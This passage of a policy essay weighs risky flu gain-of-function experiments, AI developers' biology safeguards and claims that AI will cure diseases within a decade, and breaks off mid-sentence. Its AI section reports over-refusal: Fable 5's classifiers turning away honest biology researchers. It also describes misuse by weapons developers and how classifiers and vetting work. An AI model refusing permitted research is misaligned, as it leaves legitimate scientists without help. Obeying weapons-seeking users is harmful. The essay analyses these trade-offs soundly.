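*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* then extends the estimate to the world. It doubles the risk to account for deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious as accidents, and multiplies it by four, assuming a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year.

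Gryphon was more confident in comparing the risks of different experiments than in estimating their absolute risk, because too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, two of its staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for basic research on laboratory accidents. Gryphon also described the benefits without quantifying them, so the officials who had commissioned a risk and benefit assessment had no figure for lives saved to compare with the lives at risk. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson complains that nobody ever weighed the risks against the benefits, and that the study began only after the controversy.

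### What the experiments might be good for

If scientists know which genetic changes make bird flu contagious among mammals, they can look for those changes in samples from poultry and patients. Finding them might lead a government to cull birds sooner or start making a vaccine before people begin infecting one another. The mutations in Fouchier's virus had all appeared in natural strains, though never together, so wild bird flu might already have been evolving toward spreading among mammals.

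Critics doubt that the warning would be useful. A change that matters in one strain may not matter in another, and a virus can spread far before anyone tests it. Wain-Hobson adds that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that a coronavirus caused the first one after the 2011 experiments. In *Headwinds and harm*, he replies to Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, who argued in August 2026 that the United States needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. He asks for one example of a test, drug or vaccine that came from making a pathogen more dangerous.

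His question separates two kinds of work that defenders sometimes group together. Manufacturers use viruses altered to grow well in eggs to make flu vaccine, a clear benefit of gain-of-function research in the broad sense. But those viruses do not have to spread better between people, so vaccine production is not a direct argument for experiments that increase transmission.

Safer methods may also provide much of the same knowledge. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply a principle from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments written after the Nazi doctors' trial. Under this principle, an experiment that puts lives at risk must offer a humanitarian benefit that offsets the risk and that safer methods cannot provide. Researchers can instead study single viral proteins, compare viruses already found in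 birds and people, or work on vaccines that protect against many strains. Only benefits those methods would not provide count in favour of the riskier experiment.

Suppose flu pandemics happen four times a century and kill 10 million people each time, an average of 400,000 deaths a year. If a year's work at one laboratory cut that toll by 0.1%, it would save an average of 400 lives a year. That is more than the 200 expected deaths at the corrected low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but far fewer than the 1.4 million at the high end. If safer methods could save 360 of those 400 lives, the experiments would save only 40 more, fewer than the expected deaths even at the low end. Fouchier's estimate of the risk is low enough that the experiments would still be well worth doing.

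The experiments should be judged by comparing the deaths they prevent with the deaths they cause. Fauci wrote in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature than from the research, and that this was a main reason to do it. But in the example above, where a natural pandemic is 400 times as likely as an escape at Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability, the experiments can still cause more deaths than they prevent.

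Stopping research can also lead to deaths. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying a better treatment could leave many people uncured. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says that such a broad ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre, that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. His argument is much stronger for tuberculosis research than for the 2011 flu experiments.

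### Choosing without a reliable probability

A decision-maker can average experts' estimates even when they differ by a factor of millions, weighting each by her confidence in it. If she is 99% sure that Fouchier is right and gives a 1% chance to the lowest probability from Lipsitch and Inglesby, she should put the yearly risk at about one in a million, some 33,000 times Fouchier's figure. The expected toll is between 2 and 1,400 deaths a year, depending on how deadly the virus is. The higher estimate determines the average unless she is almost certain that it is wrong.

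One possible reason to trust expected value less is that anyone could use it to stop any research by inventing a frightening number. An estimate such as 1% therefore needs evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby's had it, since they started from infections that people had actually caught.

The precautionary principle offers a way to act without an agreed probability. Under a mild version, which governments adopted at the Rio environmental summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters show it is safe. The Cambridge review board began by demanding similar proof of safety.

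In decision theory, the maximin rule chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. *A Plea for Caution*, a 2012 argument against keeping the altered flu viruses, gives great weight to the worst case, an accidental release that kills millions before a vaccine can help. But it also argues that such a release is fairly likely and that the benefits are limited, and maximin would ignore both points. Maximin might not even favour a ban, because the worst result of stopping the research is a natural pandemic that the research would have prevented.

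Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made a similar objection to the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option carries risks, including regulating and doing nothing, so a principle that forbids any serious risk forbids every option. For example, it would rule out both strict and lenient drug approval, since either can lead to deaths. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

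Stephen Gardiner replied, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), that people should use the worst-case rule only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and face other options that could end in disaster. The threats must also be realistic. The flu experiments clearly meet the first of these conditions. They meet the second only if safer methods would provide most of the benefit, and a ban guarantees very little if a natural pandemic could be just as deadly.

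In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel answers Sunstein differently. He accepts a precaution only if the same principle, applied with the same standard of evidence, would not forbid it. To rule out a ban on the flu experiments, their defenders would need evidence that the ban could lead to millions of deaths, about as strong as the evidence that an escape could. They don't have that evidence, because nobody has shown that the experiments led to a vaccine. Suspending tuberculosis research might well fail Steel's test, since the disease is already killing people and an escape is less likely to cause a global disaster.

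Sunstein's objection therefore works against a rule that looks only at the risks of acting, but not against every form of precaution. He accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes, under which regulators may focus on the worst case when they can't assign it a probability.

### The value of waiting

Economists give another reason for caution, which doesn't require a worst-case rule. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a value of its own when an action is irreversible and more information is expected.

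Suppose a line of research would save 1,000 lives a year for ten years, but there is a 10% chance that it would cause an outbreak in its first year that kills 50,000 people. Starting now would save 10,000 lives and cause 5,000 deaths on average, for a net gain of 5,000 lives. If a one-year safety study could show whether the research would cause the outbreak, it would be better to wait for the result. There would be a 90% chance of going ahead and saving 9,000 lives over the remaining nine years, for an average gain of 8,100 lives.

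The case for waiting depends on learning something during the delay. If the study revealed nothing and the research went ahead anyway, the year's delay and 1,000 deaths would have brought no benefit. The American funding pause lasted three years and produced a long report and a new review process, but officials still did not know how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Funding research on those mistakes during the pause would have made the delay easier to justify.

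Deaths caused by delay are irreversible too, so irreversibility alone doesn't favour waiting. But a government can limit the losses from a pause by restarting the programme, while it may have no way to limit a pandemic. Publishing is also hard to reverse. The advisory board could delay the 2011 papers, but once they were published, nobody could take back what readers had learned.

### Tests for an acceptable experiment

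Selgelid's analysis, which the NIH commissioned, sets out eight considerations. Research should address an important need, and its expected benefits should be in proportion to its risks. Researchers should reduce the risks as far as they reasonably can and be able to manage those that remain. The risks and benefits should be shared fairly, and decisions should be based on evidence, follow good democratic governance and involve other countries. Selgelid treats these as matters of degree, so the more fully an experiment satisfies them, the easier it is to justify.

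In its 2016 report, the federal advisory board called for extra review of experiments likely to produce a virus that is both highly contagious and highly dangerous. A proposal would have to show, among other things, that its benefits justified its risks, that no safer method would work as well, and that the laboratory could handle the danger. The board also concluded that some studies, even scientifically excellent ones, should not be done at all because their potential benefits do not justify the risks.

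The 2026 policy sounds stricter, since it says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but the review body will still have to do some weighing to decide what the ban covers. A footnote to the definition of the banned research says that officials should weigh possible medical benefits against the possible harm. A flat prohibition would avoid disputes over unreliable probabilities, but without a much clearer definition it would keep stopping research that is not especially dangerous.

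Selgelid's fairness test is the hardest for the flu experiments to pass. In 2007 Indonesia, which had many cases of H5N1, stopped sharing virus samples because it expected companies to use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. People in poor countries would probably also have the least access to hospitals and vaccines if a virus escaped from a laboratory. Hansson would require that the people exposed to the risk also benefit, so they would need some assurance of receiving the vaccines.

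### When the risk crosses borders

An institution has the weakest claim to accept this risk, because it gains grants and prestige from the work and its neighbours did not choose its managers. The 2026 policy requires universities that propose research of possible concern to set up review groups of at least five qualified scientists without conflicts of interest. It only encourages them to include local residents, whereas Cambridge gave its residents much more power in 1976.

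Funders have a wider view, but no stronger public mandate to decide. The US government paid for the 2011 studies, which were carried out in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. American voters could at least hold their government to account for the research, but people in Rotterdam, where some of it was done, could not vote out the officials who had funded it.

A national government can claim to decide for its citizens, but only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If a pandemic killed the same share of people everywhere, the US government would ignore about 96% of the deaths by counting only American ones. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, noted that no international rules governed whether such research should go ahead.

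Giving every country a veto would let one government block research that might save lives everywhere. If each country decides for itself, one country's misjudgement can expose all the others to a dangerous experiment, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analysed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous experiment safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. The more their estimates of the risk vary, the more the outcome depends on the most optimistic laboratory.

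Countries could instead accept risks from one another on shared terms, as drivers do. They would agree on safety standards, allow foreign inspectors, tell one another about dangerous experiments in advance, and share any vaccines. Such an agreement would give governments a part in the decision and a reason to accept it, though it would not give each person a choice. An experiment outside the agreement would need a much stronger justification, because the government that approved it would be exposing people to risk without giving them a say or promising them any benefit.

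One government's refusal to fund the work is easier to defend, since it does not expose foreigners to a new danger, although it may deprive them of a vaccine. But it can remove only part of the risk. If a quarter of the research is done in the United States, ending all of it there would reduce the world's risk by about a quarter, or by less if scientists moved to countries with weaker rules. The American policy encourages other countries to stop such research but can't require them to.

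## Limits on biology in AI models: the developer decides who may use them

The American ban on funding dangerous virus research applies to experiments, which need a laboratory and trained staff. An AI company can offer expert help with biology to anyone with an account, and it mostly decides for itself what help to give. Anthropic blocked almost every biology question when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. AI researchers soon objected that the company was sending biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

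Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew it would turn away many honest users, but thought that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic could also have held back the whole model until it had better safeguards, which would have taken weeks or months.

### Why one answer can help a vaccine researcher and an attacker

To make a vaccine, researchers need to know how a virus causes disease, and for a live vaccine they have to grow the virus itself. Someone planning an attack wants some of the same knowledge. Medicines can raise the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure collapse.

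A question's wording often reveals little about why someone is asking it. A student, a drug company and an attacker may all ask the same thing, and the attacker can pretend to be a student.

Drug-design tools have this problem too. Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) describes how researchers reversed the purpose of such a tool in 2022 and generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, though only as computer designs.

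### How developers limit biology

Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's responses for restricted topics. When a classifier detects one, a less capable model, Opus 5, takes over from Fable 5. Anthropic also monitors conversations afterwards, pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and protects its models from theft. Both Anthropic and OpenAI give some researchers fuller access after checking who they are and what they are working on.

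Developers of specialised biological models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners trained Evo 2 on DNA from across the living world, but left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This makes the model less useful to attackers, but also to honest researchers who study those viruses, even if the developer has vetted them. The protection may not last, because anyone can download Evo 2, and someone with the missing data could train it further.

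Testing each model separately may also miss some dangers. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that a general AI system and a specialised biological tool may be able to do things together that neither can do alone.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence about beginners comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. The tasks used a type of virus that is common in gene therapy and isn't known to cause disease. About half the participants had only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

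Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

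Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% of participants grew cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even so, the AI group lost confidence in AI over the eight weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

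The researchers made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate tasks. But the models used in the trial are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist could correct mistakes that would defeat a beginner. The trial is therefore somewhat reassuring about amateurs with 2025 models, but provides little evidence about experts with 2026 models. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, though the funders had no authority over the design, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

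### Anthropic's evidence about its own models

Anthropic publishes safety documents called system cards with its models. They set a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with creating new kinds. The 2026 system cards treat the lower threshold as reached but not the higher one. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else".

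Anthropic has tested this kind of help by giving people up to two days to plan how they would acquire a hypothetical biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. The test measures how good the plans are, and the laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that beginners could carry out a better plan. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and could be biased towards overstating the danger, which makes the model sound powerful, or understating it, which makes the model easier to sell.

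Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers activity by real users that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its case studies concerned biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons, and Anthropic banned accounts in response, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, said it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

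These cases are evidence that people with worrying aims use ordinary AI models, but not of how many do, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and can't count the users it failed to notice. The users' intentions are also hard to establish. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports the company's warning that bad actors could use the benefits of biological research to maintain "plausible deniability". If so, an honest researcher can also be mistaken for a weapons developer.

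Outsiders mostly cannot check Anthropic's account of what happened, and The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos models. The stricter limits on those models may have worked, or the weaker models may have been good enough for what these users wanted.

### What the limits cost honest researchers

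In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifiers. In its own tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. This is the closest available figure to a rate of wrongful refusals, but it doesn't show how many questions were sent there by mistake, before or after the retraining.

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive when the company had meant to allow what was blocked. But it means to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a classifier that turns away an honest virologist has worked as intended, and even a perfect count of false positives would not include her.

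The August change mainly helped students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic says Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some low-risk questions also remain blocked, as The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports.

Professional researchers therefore depend on vetted access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialised model, at first available only to qualified business customers in the United States. In September it became available to eligible organisations worldwide, which must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users on secure systems. OpenAI is working with large drug companies such as Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience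 with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a separate scheme for organisations developing defences against biological threats.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted use of the company's other models, but only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with good aims. Even institutions with special access can't get help with weapons.

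Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life science professionals looser biology limits on several models. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company announced another programme, developed with the US government, for the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. It said it expected to start enrolling scientists soon.

A large drug company can easily meet conditions like OpenAI's. A small university group with no security staff and no contract with OpenAI may do equally honest work and still not qualify. If such groups are more common in poor countries, the limits will hinder research into those countries' diseases most, even though their people are as exposed to a pandemic as anyone else.

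The loss to patients is harder to estimate. A scientist who is refused can still use Opus 5, or a narrow tool such as AlphaFold, so patients lose only the difference between the best help and the next best. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes Mythos and Opus models doing early-stage drug development work. But the company also says that many ways to speed up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on better science.

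### Refusing an honest scientist or helping an attacker

A developer can err by refusing an honest scientist or by helping a malicious one. Drug regulators can make similar errors, but a bad drug harms the people who take it, and the regulator can withdraw it.

Malicious users are rare, so even with a very accurate check, most of the people refused will be honest. Suppose one applicant in 100,000 is malicious, and a check catches 99% of malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 applicants, it would refuse about 1,000 honest ones and probably the malicious one. The check might still be worth having despite these mistakes.

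Whether a complete block on biology is better than opening the model to everyone depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose the block keeps 10,000 honest research projects a year from using the model, and that this leads to an average of 0.01 deaths per project, because most would have failed or can go ahead without the model. The block then leads to 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that opening the model to everyone would create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people and would not have happened otherwise. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, so the block is better, even though in almost every year it would hinder 10,000 honest projects and prevent no attack.

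Vetting could be better still. Suppose it lets through 95% of the honest projects and removes 95% of the extra danger. The refusals then cost 5 lives a year and the remaining danger costs 50. The table shows what happens to the total if only the chance of an attack changes:

| Yearly chance of an attack if everyone has access | Expected deaths if the developer blocks everyone | With vetting | With access for everyone |
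|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 505 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 55 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | about 5 | 1 |

Blocking everyone is best if the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 500, giving everyone access is best if it is below about 1 in 190,000, and vetting is best in between. The choice also depends on the value of the research. If each stopped project led to 0.2 deaths instead of 0.01, a complete block would lead to 2,000 deaths a year. Giving everyone access would then be better than a block even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, although vetting would be better than both.

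These figures are all invented, and researchers lack the evidence to replace them with real ones. Even if they knew exactly how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory, they would still have to estimate how many people want to carry out an attack, how many of them have the skill and equipment, and how many would get caught. Someone who puts extra weight on not contributing to a killing would set stricter limits than the table alone would support, even though the attacker would bear most of the blame.

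The danger also depends on other developers. If a rival releases an equally capable model without limits, attackers can use that one, and refusing honest scientists no longer protects many people. As with the flu laboratories, the most permissive developer can undo everyone else's caution. The limits on Fable 5 therefore make most sense if Anthropic is right that the model offers help nobody can get elsewhere.

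### Who should set the line

Companies have the best information. In a passage KEYT quotes, Anthropic argues that AI providers can see threats in real-world use that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations" can't. But on Estlund's view of expertise, having the best information doesn't give companies the right to decide for the patients who need the research, or for everyone an attack could kill.

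Anthropic also has a commercial interest in biology. It bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, and in September 2026 its head of life sciences confirmed that it has its own biology laboratory, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). Anthropic says it wants to work on rare diseases and other needs that the drug industry neglects, and that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. But when it published its protein-design results, which came partly from a Mythos model, it was still blocking life science research in its most capable model. A company in this position could gain by refusing a competitor access, even if it never intends to benefit that way.

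Scientists who think a company has treated them unfairly may have nowhere to appeal. For example, Anthropic runs a programme that gives researchers free credits to use Claude. It assesses each application for biosecurity risks, and under the programme's rules its decisions are final and binding.

Journals and funders have less power over AI companies than over scientists. A journal can refuse a paper or ask its authors to leave out details, but a company can release a model without publishing a paper. A funder can require safeguards as a condition of a grant. That could work for academic models like Evo 2, but not for a company that relies on private investors.

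Artem Trotsyuk and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere have proposed a framework for researchers who use AI in medicine. Stanford HAI reports that it grew out of ethics reviews in which researchers wanted to prevent misuse but didn't know how. The framework asks researchers to identify how someone could misuse their work, build in protections such as restricted access, and keep reviewing the risks and protections throughout the project. It also suggests procedures for stopping a project or a particular user when the risks outweigh the benefits. That test is sensible, but a research team can't easily apply it to an attack whose probability nobody knows, and the team has a stake in continuing the project.

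Elected governments have a better claim to decide than companies do, but current laws leave most of the decision to companies. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. Neither law specifies which biology questions a model may answer or which scientists should have fuller access.

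It would be difficult to write that much detail into a law. Anthropic rewrote its classifiers' rules in several weeks, and a parliament would rarely be as quick. A government could instead decide how much danger is acceptable and what a vetting scheme has to check, and leave the classifiers to the companies. Outside groups are already working on common standards. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, set out one approach for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. An independent body could then inspect a sample of approvals and refusals and hear appeals, so a refused virologist could get a second opinion from someone who doesn't sell the model or compete with her.

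## The promise of cures within a decade: what slower AI would cost patients

Blocking one model's answers about biology does patients little harm if scientists can use the next best model. Slowing frontier AI as a whole could harm them far more, depending on how many cures faster progress would have brought and how soon.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for prospective shareholders. Amodei says in it that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

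According to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who had already dismissed similar predictions as "hype" with no precedent. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, called proof from human trials "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals called the timelines "complete BS". His evidence, Kalinic reports, is that Vertex tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds and none produced a working drug on its own. That test is demanding, because a tool that only helped Vertex's chemists work faster would fail it.

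Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to investors, which Constantin also quotes, writing that AI could bring cures "within reach" and was "potentially" able to cure these diseases. A cure could be within reach years before it has passed its trials and reached nearly everyone who needs it, which must happen before a disease becomes a relic. Amodei wrote in August that saying AI will cure cancer is "more a cliché than it is inspiring". A company selling shares has a reason to promise a lot, but the promise could still be true.

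### Where the ten years come from

The claim goes back to Amodei's 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, as IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* explains. The 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, but the video gives investors a date without that condition. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he warned that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong".

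In the essay, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. Experiments take time, data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, and people and their rules can slow things down. He expected these bottlenecks to hold AI back at first, but thought that over time it would find ways around many of them, for example by designing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments.

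He also argued that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that cleverer researchers could have made many of them sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. A million tireless researchers might have realized this sooner.

He answered that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a benefit. Trials can quickly show that a very effective drug works, as they did for the COVID-19 vaccines. This is a good argument that trials of such drugs can be smaller, but a weaker argument that they can be shorter. People catch COVID-19 within weeks, but Alzheimer's develops over many years, so a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take years even if the drug worked perfectly. Researchers could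 use a surrogate measure instead of waiting for the disease to develop, but most confirmatory trials of cancer drugs approved that way did not show longer survival.

According to IBTimes UK, Amodei told the medical news site STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He blamed limits in current AI, in researchers' ability to use it, and in the infrastructure around research.

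### A drug designed by AI

Rentosertib is one of the best tests so far of what AI can do for medicine, because AI helped both choose its biological target and design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes it steadily harder to breathe. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Software from Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, identified a protein called TNIK as a possible cause of the scarring, and other software generated molecules to block that protein.

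*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for the last tests before human trials. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account, reports that the company's projects took an average of 13 months from their start to the choice of a molecule, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18-month figure because it comes from the industry.

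The first trial in patients was a phase 2a trial, a small study of safety and early signs of benefit. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. Patients also kept taking their usual medicines.

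The main sign of benefit was a change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in those who took the placebo. Given the margins of error reported in AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the true change could plausibly be a rise of 10.9 to 185.9 ml with the drug, and anything from a fall of 116.1 ml to a rise of 75.6 ml with the placebo. The difference between the groups is about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from those margins gives a range of about −10 to 250 ml, so luck could account for it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the 98.4 ml a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but that figure is the change within the treated group.

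AJMC adds that the results on quality of life were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg reported that their coughing improved. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and tolerable on this evidence, with rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium. Twelve weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

A larger trial began in September 2026. It aims to follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks and will mainly measure how much lung capacity they lose in that time, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Success would mean a slower decline, which is valuable but isn't a cure. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the trial's leader expects approval three to four years after the start "under favorable conditions", which would be 2029 or 2030. AI may have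 saved Insilico a year or two at the beginning, but the drug has since gone through its human trials at an ordinary pace.

### How often AI-designed drugs succeed

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed phase 2, the first test of whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, though it is based on a small number of molecules. These results suggest that AI has become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but that choosing the right target remains hard.

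A Goldman Sachs analysis of roughly 100 candidates is more hopeful about phase 2. It estimates that about 10% of candidates will become new drugs, compared with 6% historically, according to Faster, Please's *Must AI cure cancer?*. But very few AI-designed drugs have finished phase 3, the large trials that usually decide approval, so the 10% estimate must depend partly on assumptions about how the others will do.

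NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* reported in November 2026 that no AI-designed drug had yet achieved "full clinical adoption". Whether that stays true depends partly on what counts as AI-designed. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, entered phase 3 before rentosertib did, and its designers relied on software that combines physics with machine learning. AI has also helped find new uses for existing drugs. In early 2020 the company BenevolentAI suggested that baricitinib, an arthritis pill, might help people with COVID-19, and the FDA approved it for hospitalized COVID-19 patients in 2022. Doctors already knew a good deal about its safety, so this took much less time than developing a new drug.

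### What AI speeds up and what stays slow

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut about three years from the 10 to 15 it usually takes to develop a drug. Half of that saving would come from faster discovery, and the rest from recruiting trial patients and analysing data more quickly. Three years would matter a lot to patients, but it is far less than the century of progress in a decade that Amodei estimates. However, Goldman Sachs assumes tools like today's, while Amodei assumes AI that is better than any human scientist.

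Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, doubts that more intelligence would help as much as Amodei thinks. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she says that medical knowledge once took 50 years to double and now takes 73 days by some estimates, yet the number of new treatments has stayed flat. There are already more scientists than laboratories can support. Her warning is fair, but more papers by ordinary researchers are weak evidence about what far better researchers would do, and Amodei's argument relies on a few important discoveries.

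Javorsky's point about data is harder to answer. AI reads mammograms well because hospitals have millions of images that radiologists have already labelled. It can predict whether a compound will be toxic because companies have kept records of toxic ones. Nobody has comparable data on how a tumour, its blood supply and the immune system change together inside one patient. Biology also lacks general laws as complete as those of physics for a computer to work from. Javorsky says that computers covering the whole Earth couldn't simulate a minute of a human body from physics. An AI might not need such a simulation. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without simulating every atom, but it learned from shapes that scientists had spent decades measuring.

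In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agrees with most of Javorsky's case. He adds that many failed drugs probably do work for some patients, but that nobody knows biology well enough to tell which ones. However, he thinks Javorsky underrates algorithms. In his view, beating cancer will take AI that reasons much better about chemistry and biology, as well as changes to how companies develop drugs. AI may come to reason better as models improve, but that alone would not fix how companies develop drugs.

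A company can abandon a drug that works because it is unlikely to be profitable. Marcus repeats Javorsky's example of tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was difficult to make and close to losing its patent, so further spending on it made little financial sense. New antibiotics are unprofitable because doctors have to use them sparingly to prevent resistance. Rentosertib may face a similar problem. The two existing drugs for the disease are about to become cheaper as their patents expire, which would make them difficult to displace, according to Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*.

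Patients also have to get the treatment. Drugs cure about 95% of people with hepatitis C who take them, but two-thirds of patients don't receive proper treatment, according to research cited in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026). Huffington cites an estimate that 80% of chronic disease and early death comes from how people live. Medicines can make up for some of that, as blood pressure pills do, but only for people who can get them and keep taking them.

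### The cost of a year's delay

Nobody knows how many lives slower AI would cost, but a simple formula shows what the answer depends on:

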